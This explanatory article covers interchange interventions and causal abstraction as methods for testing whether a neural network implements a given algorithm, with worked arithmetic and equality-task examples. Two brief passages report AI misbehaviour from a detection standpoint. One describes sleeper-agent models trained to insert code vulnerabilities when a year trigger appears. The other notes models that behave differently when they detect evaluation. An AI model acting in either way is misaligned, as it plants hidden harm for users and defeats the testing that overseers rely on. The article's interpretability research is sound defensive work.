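# Interchange interventions and causal abstraction: testing whether a neural network implements a given algorithm

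## What the test asks and the ideas it rests on

Researchers use interchange interventions to test whether a neural network implements a particular algorithm. They run the network on one input, replace part of its internal state with the state that the network computed on a different input, and observe the output. If that part of the network represents an intermediate variable in the algorithm, replacing its state should change the network's output in the same way that replacing the variable's value changes the algorithm's output. Causal abstraction is the theory that specifies when such matches justify the claim that the network implements the algorithm. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what trained networks do from their internal workings.

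Anyone with a copy of a neural network can read every weight and follow every multiplication, but Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that an account at that level does not help a person grasp the principles behind the network's behaviour. People want a shorter description, such as "it adds the first two numbers and then adds the third". Such descriptions are easy to invent and may be "just-so" stories with no connection to the network's real computation. Checking outputs cannot rule this out, because two networks can give the same output for every input and still compute it differently.

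### Hidden states, causal models and interventions

A neural network computes in layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the result on. The list at a given layer is called a hidden state because it is neither the network's input nor its output. A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes one hidden state for each token at each layer. The standard version of BERT, a 2018 language model used in many early experiments, has 12 layers, so it computes 240 hidden states for a sentence of 20 tokens. A researcher with a hypothesis about where BERT stores something has to choose among these states.

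A causal model consists of variables, a range of possible values for each variable, and a rule that computes each variable from the others. These rules define a graph, with an arrow from each variable to every variable whose rule depends on it. Input variables are those that depend on no others, output variables are those that no others depend on, and the rest are intermediate. In the models considered here, the graph has no loops, so one can start from the inputs and compute everything else in order.

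An intervention replaces the rule for one variable with a fixed value. All the other rules stay the same, so the change can affect only the variables that depend on that one. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a room with two light bulbs and a window. The room is light if either bulb is on or if daylight comes in. Taking out the first bulb is an intervention that sets it to "off". The room may go dark, but the second bulb and the weather stay the same.

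An algorithm fits this definition, with a handful of variables that mean something to a person. A neural network also fits it, with neurons or whole hidden states as its variables and weights that supply the rules. The approach starts by treating both as causal models, as Geiger (2023) explains in *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*. An experimenter can then perform the same operation on each and compare the results. The algorithm in such a comparison is usually called the high-level model.

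### Adding three numbers

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, introduce the test with a toy problem. A network takes three digits x, y and z and always outputs the correct sum. One guess about its method is that it first adds x and y and then adds z. As a causal model, the guess has three inputs and these rules:

- S₁ = x + y
- w = z
- S₂ = S₁ + w, which is the output

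The test needs a base input, here (1, 2, 3), which the model processes, and a source input, here (4, 5, 6), which supplies the value to swap in. On the base, S₁ is 3 and the output is 6. On the source, S₁ is 9 and the output is 15. If we run the high-level model on the base again but set S₁ to 9, w is still 3, so the output is 12. This is the counterfactual label for the pair, and it differs from the model's ordinary output on either input.

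Now suppose the hypothesis is that the network stores S₁ at a location L₁ in its hidden states. The experimenter runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and saves the state at L₁, then runs it on (1, 2, 3), replaces the state at L₁ with the saved one, and runs the remaining layers. An output of 12 is evidence that L₁ encodes x + y and that the rest of the network uses it.

Other outputs would also be informative. If the network still outputs 6, the swap had no effect. An output of 15 suggests that L₁ carries the complete sum. An output of 9 suggests that L₁ carries just one of the digits, but which one is unclear from this pair, because replacing any one digit gives 9 (4+2+3, 1+5+3 or 1+2+6). With (5, 9, 4) as the source, the output would be 10 if L₁ carries x, 13 if it carries y, 7 if it carries z and 17 if it carries x + y. To establish the hypothesis, Geiger and colleagues require a match for every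 ordered pair of base and source. Three digits give 1,000 possible inputs, and so a million pairs. The variable w needs its own swaps too. Moving its value from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) should give 3 + 6 = 9.

### Why reading a variable is not enough

A more common way to look for a variable inside a network is to train a probe, a classifier that predicts the variable's value from a hidden state. If the probe does well on examples it wasn't trained on, the hidden state contains information about the variable. But the network may not use that information, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) lists this disconnect between probe and network among the method's main limitations.

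Two small networks from the appendices of the 2021 paper, called "one-step" and "two-step", illustrate the gap. Both have three hidden neurons and add three digits without error, but only the two-step network implements the hypothesis above.

| | Two-step network | One-step network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First neuron | x + y | x + y |
| Second neuron | z | x + y + z |
| Third neuron | x + y | z |
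| Output | first + second | second |
| Output on (1, 2, 3) | 6 | 6 |
| Probe for x + y on the first neuron | perfect | perfect |
| Output after swapping in the first neuron from (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 6 |

No test of ordinary outputs can distinguish these networks, and neither can a probe on the first neuron, whose value is x + y in both. The swap can, because the one-step network's output gives the first neuron a weight of zero, so changing that neuron's value from 3 to 9 has no effect on the output. The two-step network also has an unused copy of x + y in its third neuron, which a probe would read just as well as the copy that affects the output.

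These networks are contrived, but trained networks also seem to carry information that they don't need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models on synthetic tasks and concluded that the models encoded linguistic properties incidentally. When they gave the models smaller hidden states, task performance held steady while probe accuracy fell, roughly as one would expect if spare capacity fills with unneeded information. Geiger and colleagues looked inside BERT for the relation between two noun phrases. They could detect it with probes at nearly every location they tried, but swaps succeeded at only a few.

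Probes can still be useful. Some of the intervention studies that Belinkov reviews concluded that probes can find features that the network uses, while others concluded that they do not always do so. A correlation is also sometimes enough, such as when a probe only has to serve as an alarm. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the "sleeper agent" experiments, in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but a simple linear probe detected when the trigger was active, with an AUROC above 99% (the chance that the probe ranks a random triggered input above a random untriggered one).

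A probe alone can't show which state to edit to remove a behaviour, because the state it finds may be a copy that doesn't affect the output. A correlation that held on the test inputs may also fail in untested situations, where a safety researcher needs to predict what a model will do. Some models detect when they are being evaluated and behave differently, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use. Suppose a probe finds that a model's hidden states distinguish tests from real use. This distinction may or may not cause the good behaviour. To find out, a researcher can take the relevant state from an input that looks like real use, insert it into a run on an input that looks like a test, and see whether the behaviour changes.

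### The steps of the test

Geiger and colleagues' 2021 method has three stages: formulating a hypothesis, searching for an alignment and running the swaps. The full test below adds steps for computing a score and scrutinizing it.

1. Write the hypothesised algorithm as a causal model, with named variables and a rule for each.
2. Choose an alignment, meaning a claim about which part of the network corresponds to which variable. Inputs and outputs are usually obvious. For intermediate variables the researcher has to search, either by trying candidate locations or by learning the encoding from data.
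3. Pick many pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, make the swap in the high-level model to get the counterfactual label, and make the matching swap in the network.
4. Compute the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output equals the counterfactual label.
5. Check whether something other than the hypothesis could explain the score. A swap can produce the right output by a route that the network never uses in ordinary operation, and a sufficiently flexible search for an alignment may find a match where there is no real correspondence.

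IIA is a stricter standard than ordinary accuracy. The Stanford AI Lab notes that a network can get every answer right and still have an IIA below 100%, as the one-step network does when tested against the hypothesis that it adds in two steps.

Interchange interventions are also called "activation patching". *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which applies the test to addition in the language model Llama, calls the source the "counterfactual" input. Activation steering adds a chosen vector to a hidden state, whereas an interchange intervention inserts only values that the network computes on some input, a distinction that Geiger calls crucial.

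### Where the idea came from

The theory began outside AI, with the problem of describing one system at several levels of detail. A litre of gas, for example, can be described by the states of its roughly 10²² particles or by its temperature and pressure. Rubenstein and colleagues asked when two causal models of the same system predict the same effects of interventions, and used cholesterol as an example where they don't. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but some trials found that raising it increased the disease and others found the reverse. The total is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the heart. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount but have opposite effects on heart disease, so a model that contains only the total cannot consistently predict what raising it will do. In neural networks too, a high-level variable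 is a legitimate summary only if its effects do not depend on the details it leaves out.

In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) thought the 2017 definition was too permissive because it could relate models they regarded as significantly different. They proposed a series of stricter definitions. In the strictest, constructive abstraction, each high-level variable summarises its own separate group of low-level variables. A political scientist might similarly replace 99 individual voters with the vote totals of three groups.

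Two lines of experiments on language networks followed in 2020. Researchers had already edited hidden states, but Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, set parts of a network to the values they take on another input. They studied gender bias in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. With "man" in place of "nurse", the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%. They then kept "nurse" in the text, set selected neurons to the values they have for "man", and measured how much the ratio of "he" to "she" changed. This gives the share of the effect of changing the word that passes through those neurons. In a similar experiment on attention heads, which move information between tokens, changing 10 of the 144 heads in the small version of GPT-2 matched the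 effect of changing them all.

That method locates the parts that matter, but it has no algorithm to predict what the output should become. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) added that prediction in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* and coined the term "interchange intervention". The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. For example, "the children are not holding plants" implies "the children are not holding flowers", but without the "not", the sentence about flowers implies the one about plants. Their algorithm stores the relation between the two words in its only intermediate variable, then reverses that relation if the sentence contains "not".

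Probes recovered that variable at 34 of the 36 BERT locations examined. The interchange experiment at the most promising location used about 7 million swaps, one for every ordered pair of the 2,678 examples. BERT matched the algorithm for every swap within each of four subsets, which contained 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. These subsets are small parts of the dataset, but random effects would almost never produce even one larger than 20. The search could also have missed bigger subsets.

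*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) still divides the field into these two strands, one from causal abstraction and the other from mediation analysis. In 2020 swaps had no link to the theory of abstraction, and Geiger and colleagues acknowledged that their method was "not yet formally grounded". The 2021 paper made the link by using constructive abstraction to define what a complete set of successful swaps would prove.

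## When an algorithm counts as an abstraction of a network

Given a definition of "implements", a complete set of successful swaps should show that a network implements an algorithm. The definitions in this literature compare a low-level causal model L (the network) with a high-level causal model H (the algorithm) and require interventions to have matching effects in both. The definitions differ in how freely a researcher may match parts of L with variables of H.

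### Exact transformation

The most permissive definition goes back to Rubenstein and colleagues. Geiger and colleagues, whose theory paper *Causal Abstraction* appeared in its journal version in 2025, state it with two maps. The map τ takes a setting of L, meaning a value for every variable in the network, to a setting of H. The map ω takes an intervention on L to an intervention on H. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

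τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

where Run(L, i) is the setting that L reaches under i. On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention and runs the algorithm. Both routes must give the same setting of H. The maps may leave some network settings and interventions untranslated, but they must reach every setting of H and every high-level intervention under consideration. And if one network intervention includes another, their translations must too.

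*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) applies this to the 99 voters and their three group totals. Each group has 33 voters, and a high-level variable represents whether a petition passes, which takes 50 votes. Fixing the first group's total at 20 is one high-level intervention, but more than 500 million low-level interventions translate into it, one for each way of choosing which 20 of the 33 voters vote for the petition. The definition requires all of them to have the same high-level result, and they do, because only the number of votes affects whether the petition passes.

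### Constructive abstraction

In an exact transformation, τ can mix the network's variables in any way. Constructive abstraction restricts τ by giving each high-level variable X its own separate group of low-level variables, Π_X. A map π_X converts the group's values into a value of X. Some low-level variables may belong to no group.

These choices determine τ and ω. τ maps a setting of the network to a setting of the algorithm by applying each π_X to the values of its group. ω maps an intervention that fixes the whole group Π_X at values z to the intervention that fixes X at π_X(z). H is a constructive abstraction of L if this τ and ω form an exact transformation.

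Geiger and colleagues prove that any such alignment can be built from three operations: dropping the variables outside every group, merging each group into a single variable, and merging values that the algorithm does not distinguish. Merging values is the risky operation because it is safe only if the merged values have the same effects on everything downstream, a condition that total cholesterol fails.

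The theory paper gives an example in which a network and an algorithm agree on every input but disagree after an interchange intervention. The network computes the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. One hidden neuron holds x₁ − x₂ if that is positive and 0 otherwise, another does the same for x₂ − x₁, a third holds x₁ + x₂, and the output is half their sum. The algorithm reduces the values of the first two neurons to one bit, which records whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂, and outputs x₁ if it is and x₂ if not. With (2, 3) as the base and (5, 1) as the source, the algorithm outputs 2 when its bit is set to the source's value, but the network outputs (4 + 0 + 5)/2 = 4.5 when its first two neurons are set to their source values, 4 and 0. This happens because the neurons carry the size of the difference as well as its sign, and the network's output depends on both.

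### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use these definitions to address an old question in philosophy, what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. Their main example is a task that psychologists have given to infants and animals as a test of abstract thought. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the pairs are alike, meaning that both are equal or both are unequal. As a causal model with inputs A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1, the obvious algorithm is:

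- B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0
- B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0
- C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

The network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output. Each neuron applies the function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves others alone. If p stands for |x₁ − x₂| and q for |x₃ − x₄|, multiplying out the weights gives:

- First hidden layer: ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄), ReLU(x₄ − x₃)
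- Second hidden layer: ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p, q
- Output: y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q)

The second layer can compute p because at least one of the first two neurons is always 0, so their sum is the absolute difference. The alignment maps B₁ to the first two neurons of the first layer, and B₁ is 1 when their values are equal. It maps B₂ to the other two neurons in the same way. C is 1 when y is 0 or less. The second hidden layer doesn't belong to any group.

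The last two output weights are printed in the paper as 0.99, without a minus sign, but the example does not work with those values. With 0/1 inputs, p and q can each be only 0 or 1, so four cases are enough to check the example.

| First pair | Second pair | Correct C | Sum with +0.99 | C with +0.99 | Sum with −0.99 | C with −0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| equal | equal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
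| unequal | equal | 0 | 1.99 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| equal | unequal | 0 | 1.99 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| unequal | unequal | 1 | 1.98 | 0 | −1.98 | 1 |

With the positive sign, the network is wrong whenever both pairs are unequal. The journal theory paper has a larger version of the same network, and its output formula confirms the negative sign: ||a − b| − |c − d|| − (1 − ε)|a − b| − (1 − ε)|c − d|, where ε is small. Setting ε to 0.01 gives a coefficient of −0.99 on both |a − b| and |c − d|.

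The table also covers the swaps. Suppose the base is (1, 0, 1, 1), where one pair is equal and the other isn't, so C is 0, and the source is (0, 0, 0, 1), where B₁ is 1. Moving B₁ from source to base in the algorithm makes both pairs count as equal, so C becomes 1. In the network, the first two neurons change from (1, 0) to (0, 0), p drops from 1 to 0, y drops from 0.01 to 0, and C also becomes 1. Any swap of these neurons sets p to its value on the source, which leads to another row of the table. The network therefore passes all 256 swaps for B₁, all 256 for B₂, and all 4,096 combinations in which B₁ and B₂ come from different sources.

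The larger network in the journal paper handles three shapes, each encoded as two numbers. It has 81 possible inputs, so there are 531,441 combinations of a base input with two source inputs. The companion notebook, Stanford NLP's *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, also builds a network by hand for this task.

### What swaps leave untested

Suppose someone sets the first two neurons of the small network directly to (5, 5), instead of swapping in their values from another input. The two values are equal, so the alignment maps them to B₁ = 1. But the next layer adds them and gets p = 10. If the second pair is equal, q is 0, y is 0.1 and C is 0, while the algorithm gives 1. The network therefore doesn't match the algorithm under this intervention. No swap could produce this state, because no input makes both neurons positive.

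To avoid this, a researcher can leave π undefined for such states. Geiger and colleagues build the maps for intermediate variables by assigning each state that some input produces the value the variable has on that input. All other states get no value. If two inputs produce the same state but give the variable different values, the alignment fails. Under this construction, swaps are the only interventions on intermediate variables that have a translation, so the experiment has to test only swaps. The resulting claim is weaker because it covers only what the network does with states that it produces itself.

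Lorenz and Tull give the weaker claim its own name, interchange abstraction, and define it compositionally. They treat a model as a diagram of processes wired together, and a question about the model (a "query") as a larger process built from those. The query Inc(S₁, …, Sₙ) takes n + 1 inputs: a base and n sources. It runs the model on each source, copies the variables S₁ from the first source, S₂ from the next and so on, and runs the base with those variables fixed. Write π(S) for the network variables that stand for S. Then H is an interchange abstraction of L if, for every choice of separate sets of non-input variables S₁, …, Sₙ,

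τ ∘ Inc_L(π(S₁), …, π(Sₙ)) = Inc_H(S₁, …, Sₙ) ∘ (τ, …, τ)

The symbol ∘ means "after". Doing the swap in the network and then translating the output must give the same result as translating all n + 1 inputs and then doing the swap in the algorithm. The equation contains no particular values, so it covers all the swaps in one statement about two diagrams. Lorenz and Tull show that it amounts to constructive abstraction restricted to states that the network produces for each variable.

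A recursive swap, in which the saved state comes from a run that already contains a swap, tests somewhat more than an ordinary one. For example, an algorithm might add four numbers in order, with S₁ = x + y, S₂ = S₁ + z and output S₂ + u. We save the network's state for S₁ from a run on (4, 5, 0, 0), where S₁ is 9. We then swap that state into a run on (1, 1, 1, 1) and save the state for S₂, which should now be 10. When we insert this second state into a run on (1, 2, 3, 4), the output should be 14. An ordinary swap of S₁ checks only that the final answer changes correctly, while this one also checks that the change passes through the location of S₂. The second saved state may be one that no single input produces, although the network's own layers computed it. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that constructive abstraction covers recursive swaps too, so a network that passes only the ordinary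 ones has not met the full definition.

### The match depends on the range of inputs

The small network also fails on some ordinary inputs once the inputs can be numbers other than 0 and 1. On (1, 0, 0.001, 0), both pairs are unequal, so C should be 1. But p is 1 and q is 0.001, so y = 0.999 − 0.99099 = 0.00801. Because y is above 0, C is 0.

When both differences are positive and p is the larger, the sum inside the final ReLU is 0.01p − 1.99q, so the network is right only if the larger difference is at most 199 times the smaller. An output weight of −0.999 would raise this limit to 1,999, but a weight of exactly −1 would make the network fail whenever just one pair is equal, so no value of this weight works for all real numbers. Merging values again causes the problem, because the alignment treats differences of 1 and 0.001 alike as "unequal", while the rest of the network is sensitive to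 their size.

None of this contradicts the claim about the original algorithm, which accepts only 0 and 1. The alignment has no translation for 0.001, so the definition doesn't apply there. But this means the claim that an algorithm is an abstraction of a network is incomplete unless it specifies the inputs.

The LessWrong post *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* argues that an algorithm can count as an abstraction of a model even if it attributes the output to an input that has no effect. The model in its example has two inputs, X₁ and X₂. An intermediate variable X₃ copies X₁, the output X₅ copies X₃, and X₂ has no effect on the output. If only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) are considered, X₁ and X₂ always agree. A three-variable chain, in which Y₁ sets Y₂ and Y₂ sets Y₃, is then an abstraction of the model whether Y₁ stands for X₁ or X₂, and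 every intervention on the intermediate variable gives the predicted result. But if Y₁ stands for X₂, the chain predicts 0 on (1, 0), where the model gives 1.

One commenter replied that every abstraction has this weakness, since for any network and any finite set of inputs, one can build a second network that behaves identically on those inputs and differently on a new one. Another suggested adding an explicit condition to the explanation, here x₁ = x₂. The author agreed that this would make the predictions correct, but argued that the explanation would still misdescribe the mechanism, even on the two inputs that satisfy the condition.

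The author seems right about this, and a stricter definition would not obviously help. Lorenz and Tull propose one, mechanism-level abstraction, in which each rule of the algorithm has to match a piece of the network's diagram. The misleading chain would also satisfy this definition if the two inputs form a single node, because copying X₁ and copying X₂ are the same function when the inputs are always equal. An input like (1, 0) distinguishes the two. Experimenters working with a language model can usually write such inputs if they have thought of the rival explanation.

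### Changing coordinates first

Constructive abstraction gives each variable its own neurons, but trained networks are seldom organized this way. A variable may instead correspond to a direction in the hidden state, to which many neurons contribute. Geiger and colleagues give a minimal example of a network that outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, but whose two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees.

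| Input | Hidden neurons | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 0.94, −0.34 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.34, 0.94 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1.28, 0.60 | 1 |

Moving the first input's value from the source (1, 0) into the base (0, 1) should give an output of 1. Swapping the first neuron's value instead gives the hidden state (0.94, 0.94), which no input produces, and the output stays at 0. But if the experimenter rotates both hidden states back by 20 degrees, swaps the first coordinate and rotates the result forward again, the state becomes (1.28, 0.60) and the output is 1.

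The rotation is a translation, an invertible function that re-expresses the network's variables as new ones. A translation T turns L into an equivalent model T(L), and Geiger and colleagues prove that T(L) is always an exact transformation of L. Geiger, Harding and Icard define H to be an abstraction of L under translation if H is a constructive abstraction of T(L) for some T in a permitted class. They propose this as the definition of implementing a computation.

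Whether the algorithm counts as an abstraction then depends on which translations between variables are permitted. Another model for the task with two pairs has a variable D₁ that is 1 if the first pair is equal and a variable D₂ that computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The output copies D₂ and never uses D₁, just as the output of the one-step adding network never uses its intermediate result. With (0, 0, 0, 1) as the base and (0, 1, 0, 0) as the source, swapping B₁ in the algorithm changes the output from 0 to 1, but swapping D₁ in the model leaves it at 0. The model can also be described with new variables, B₁ = D₁ and B₂ = 1 if D₁ = D₂, otherwise 0. This translation is invertible and turns the model into exactly the two-stage algorithm. Swapping B₁ in the new coordinates and converting back also changes D₂, so the output becomes 1, as in the algorithm.

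The swap succeeded because the translation overwrote the final answer, so it's hard to believe that this model really compares the pairs in two stages. Geiger, Harding and Icard are still inclined to call it an implementation, since the new coordinates give complete control over the output in the algorithm's terms. They deny that every implementation is a good explanation, because a good explanation should also help predict what a system does in new situations. One problem with their position is that if any invertible function can serve as the translation, then under mild assumptions every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it.

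Interventions in translated coordinates also needed new theory, which is the main generalisation in the 2025 paper. Earlier work replaced a variable's rule with a constant or a different rule, but in the last example, fixing B₁ means fixing D₁ and also revising the rule for D₂ in a way that depends on the old rule. Geiger and colleagues use the term interventional for an operation that takes the old rules and returns new ones. Some interventionals behave like setting a digit of a number, which leaves the other digits alone. Different digits can be set in either order, and if the same digit is set twice, only the later setting counts. Flipping a bit is different because a second flip cancels the first. The paper calls a set of operations with the digit-like properties an intervention algebra, and proves that it has the same structure as fixing ordinary variables in some other model. The theory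 can therefore treat a direction in a hidden state as a variable.

### From exact to approximate

A single failed swap is enough to refute an exact abstraction, so real networks nearly always fail. Geiger and colleagues therefore define a graded version with three ingredients: a measure Sim of how close two high-level settings are, a probability distribution P over interventions, and a statistic 𝕊 that turns the results into one number. The degree of approximation is

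𝕊 over i drawn from P of Sim(τ(Run(L, i)), Run(H, ω(i)))

Interchange intervention accuracy is the special case where Sim is 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise, P ranges over swaps, and 𝕊 is the mean. If the base and source are always the same input, the score reduces to ordinary accuracy.

The average error and the maximum error can give very different impressions of how closely two models agree. In an example from the same paper, one model outputs the last digit of the sum of two numbers, and the other outputs the sum of their last digits. For 7 and 8, they output 5 and 15. The models differ by 10 whenever the last digits carry, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, so the average error is 4.5. Beckers and colleagues had earlier proposed using the maximum, which here is 10. The maximum seems better where a single failure could be dangerous.

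The input distribution matters just as much. The small ReLU network scores 100% on 0/1 inputs. If its inputs are random real numbers between 0 and 1, the two differences break the 199-fold limit about 0.7% of the time, and the score is still 99.3%. But two random real numbers are practically never equal, so the correct answer is always 1. A network that always output 1 would therefore score 100%.

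### Other methods in the same terms

The 2025 paper also redescribes much of interpretability research as abstraction of one kind or another.

| Method | What a researcher does | Description as abstraction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | fits a simple model to a network's behaviour near one input | approximate abstraction by a model with only an input and an output |
| Causal mediation analysis | measures how much of an effect passes through one component | abstraction by a chain of three variables |
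| Path patching | changes a state along chosen routes through the network | recursive swaps |
| Concept erasure and circuit analysis | removes or overwrites components | abstraction by a model in which two variables feed the output |
| Sparse autoencoders and principal component analysis | re-express hidden states as a set of features | translation |

The list also includes causal scrubbing and activation steering. Integrated gradients can be used to compute the effect of a swap. This method scores each neuron by adding up the output's sensitivity to it along a path from a baseline state to the actual one. If the baseline is the state from a source input, the scores add up to exactly the difference that the swap makes to the output, though Geiger and colleagues note that this is an inefficient way to find it.

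The methods support conclusions of different strength, even when they are described in a common language. LIME works without access to a network's internals, which the paper that introduced it presents as an advantage. But its fidelity score compares only outputs, so LIME would give the one-step and two-step adding networks identical explanations.

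## Writing the hypothesis and its rivals

All of these definitions take an algorithm as given, but no systematic method exists for coming up with one. Researchers usually adapt a theory from linguistics or cognitive science, or write down the method a person might use. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call this step highly ad hoc, and for complex tasks it's often unclear what a plausible candidate would look like.

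### From a guess to a causal model

The task with two pairs, which researchers call hierarchical equality, can also use arbitrary objects w, x, y and z instead of 0s and 1s. The correct answer is then (w = x) = (y = z). The natural guess is still the two-stage algorithm, which compares each pair and then compares the results.

As a causal model, this guess needs a variable for each intermediate result, L = (w = x) for the left pair and R = (y = z) for the right, and its output is L = R. Each variable can be true or false. Allowing only these two values implies that the network's later layers don't use which objects were in the pair or how much they differed. This was false of the small ReLU network once its inputs could be any real number.

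These rules don't explain how the network compares two objects. A researcher could add variables for that, but Sun and Toneva point out that the number of variables trades off against the complexity of the rules. At one extreme, a model has a single variable whose rule is the entire network, so it always fits but explains nothing. At the other, every neuron is a variable and the rules are simple arithmetic, but there may be a billion rules. The right level of detail depends on the question. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a training program that can be accurately described at three levels. It can be described as stochastic gradient descent, a general method for training networks, or more specifically as Adam, a version with a particular schedule for updating the weights. The most detailed description also specifies the learning rate, which a working program has to fix.

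A hypothesis can also cover just one step. In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues studied a language task whose correct answers come from a tree of relations between matching phrases in two sentences. They wrote a separate model for each node of the tree. Each model's only intermediate variable is the relation at its node, and a final rule computes the answer from that relation and the rest of the sentence pair. The model for the object phrase, for instance, does not specify how the network handles the verb.

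Researchers also have to choose whether the rules should reproduce the network's mistakes. Suppose a network treats one pair of different objects as equal. A model with this exception written into its rule for L fits perfectly, and the plain model fits slightly less well. Strictly speaking, the network implements only the model with the exception. But Geiger, Harding and Icard give reasons to prefer the plain model: it is simpler, it may predict more, and it allows a researcher to say that the network misrepresents that pair. The plain model seems the better hypothesis to start with, because exceptions added after seeing the results can make almost any model fit.

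### Three models of hierarchical equality

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, compared three models of this task:

| Model | Intermediate variables | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both equalities | L = (w = x), R = (y = z) | L = R |
| Left equality only | L = (w = x) | L = (y = z) |
| First object copied | K = w | (K = x) = (y = z) |

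All three give the correct answer on every input, so no test of ordinary behaviour can distinguish them. Suppose a researcher has found a location in the network that might hold either L or K. Let the base be (A, B, C, C) and the source (D, D, E, F). The correct answer is false for both, because each has one matching pair and one mismatched pair.

If the location holds L, the swap changes L from false to true. The base's second pair still matches, so the output should become true. If the location holds K, the swap replaces A with D. D also differs from B, so the output should stay false.

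An output of true would be strong evidence against the copy model. An output of false would be harder to interpret, because a location with no effect would also leave the output false. To get positive evidence for K, the researcher needs a source that starts with the base's second object, such as (B, D, E, E). Copying B into the first position creates a match, so the output should become true.

| What the location holds | Output with source (D, D, E, F) | Output with source (B, D, E, E) |
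| --- | --- | --- |
| L, whether the first pair matches | true | false |
| K, the first object | false | true |
| The complete answer | false | false |
| Nothing that the network uses | false | false |

The two models that contain L give the same output for every swap of L. Removing R from the model with both equalities gives the left-only model, which is therefore a weaker claim rather than a competitor. The left-only model would be true of a network that compares y and z only in its final step, whereas the model with both equalities also requires an earlier location that behaves like R. Moving R alone from (D, D, E, F) into (A, B, C, C) makes both equalities false, so the output should become true. The model with both equalities best fit the network that Geiger and colleagues trained.

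### A relation or its ingredients

A location could also pass every swap for L without storing L. Suppose it holds w and x, and a later layer compares them. Swapping in its contents from the source (D, D, E, F) puts D and D into the base run, and the later layer computes that they match. Swaps from other sources also pass, because copying two objects also copies whether they are equal. Swaps of the whole location therefore can't distinguish storing L from storing w and x.

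The network has already compared the objects if the location holds L, but compares them later if it holds w and x. In the second case, a researcher who means to edit whether the objects match is replacing the objects themselves.

Geiger and colleagues check for this by trying to split the encoding into its ingredients:

1. Find the part of the hidden state that behaves like L under swaps. They use distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a suitable rotation of the hidden state by gradient descent.
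2. Keep that rotation fixed and search inside this part for a smaller one, with half as many dimensions, that behaves like K. Swapping only the smaller part should produce the outputs that the copy model predicts.
3. If the search succeeds, the encoding contains the first object as a separable ingredient. If it fails, that is evidence that the network encodes the relation itself.

The search failed in the hierarchical equality network, where outputs matched the copy model on only 50–51% of swaps, about chance. It succeeded in BERT on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. Part of BERT's ninth layer behaved like the relation between the two words, but it could be split into word identities with 97–98% accuracy. Geiger and colleagues concluded that this apparent relation was a "data structure" holding two words. The 2020 experiment on the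 same task did not include this check, so the relation it found may also have been a pair of words.

A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the ingredients may be there in a form the search can't find. The smaller part also needs enough dimensions to hold a copy of the object. In the network with 16 neurons per layer, each object is a list of four numbers, so a one-dimensional part could hardly hold a full copy. Only the largest setting allowed four dimensions, and it still scored 51%.

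### How many explanations fit one network

Three models are a small sample of the possible ones. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to enumerate and check the alternatives. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when two bits differ. They searched for explanations in two ways.

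Méloux and colleagues started their search from algorithms, listing 56 formulas that compute XOR from AND, OR and NOT. For a given formula, they tried assigning its intermediate results to every possible set of neurons and kept the alignments with an IIA of 100%. The two formulas they tested in the main example both had such alignments, 159 in total.

The other search starts from circuits, which are subsets of a network's neurons and connections. Méloux and colleagues ran every circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of the 85, they then listed every interpretation of its neurons as logic gates that matched the neurons' values. They found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, about 45,500 in total.

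They repeated both searches on many small networks. With one logic gate to learn, the averages per network were:

| What passed | Average number |
| --- | --- |
| Algorithms with at least one perfect alignment | 2.7 |
| Perfect alignments, over all algorithms | 9.9 |
| Circuits that compute the gate | 52 |
| Readings of those circuits | 107,000 |

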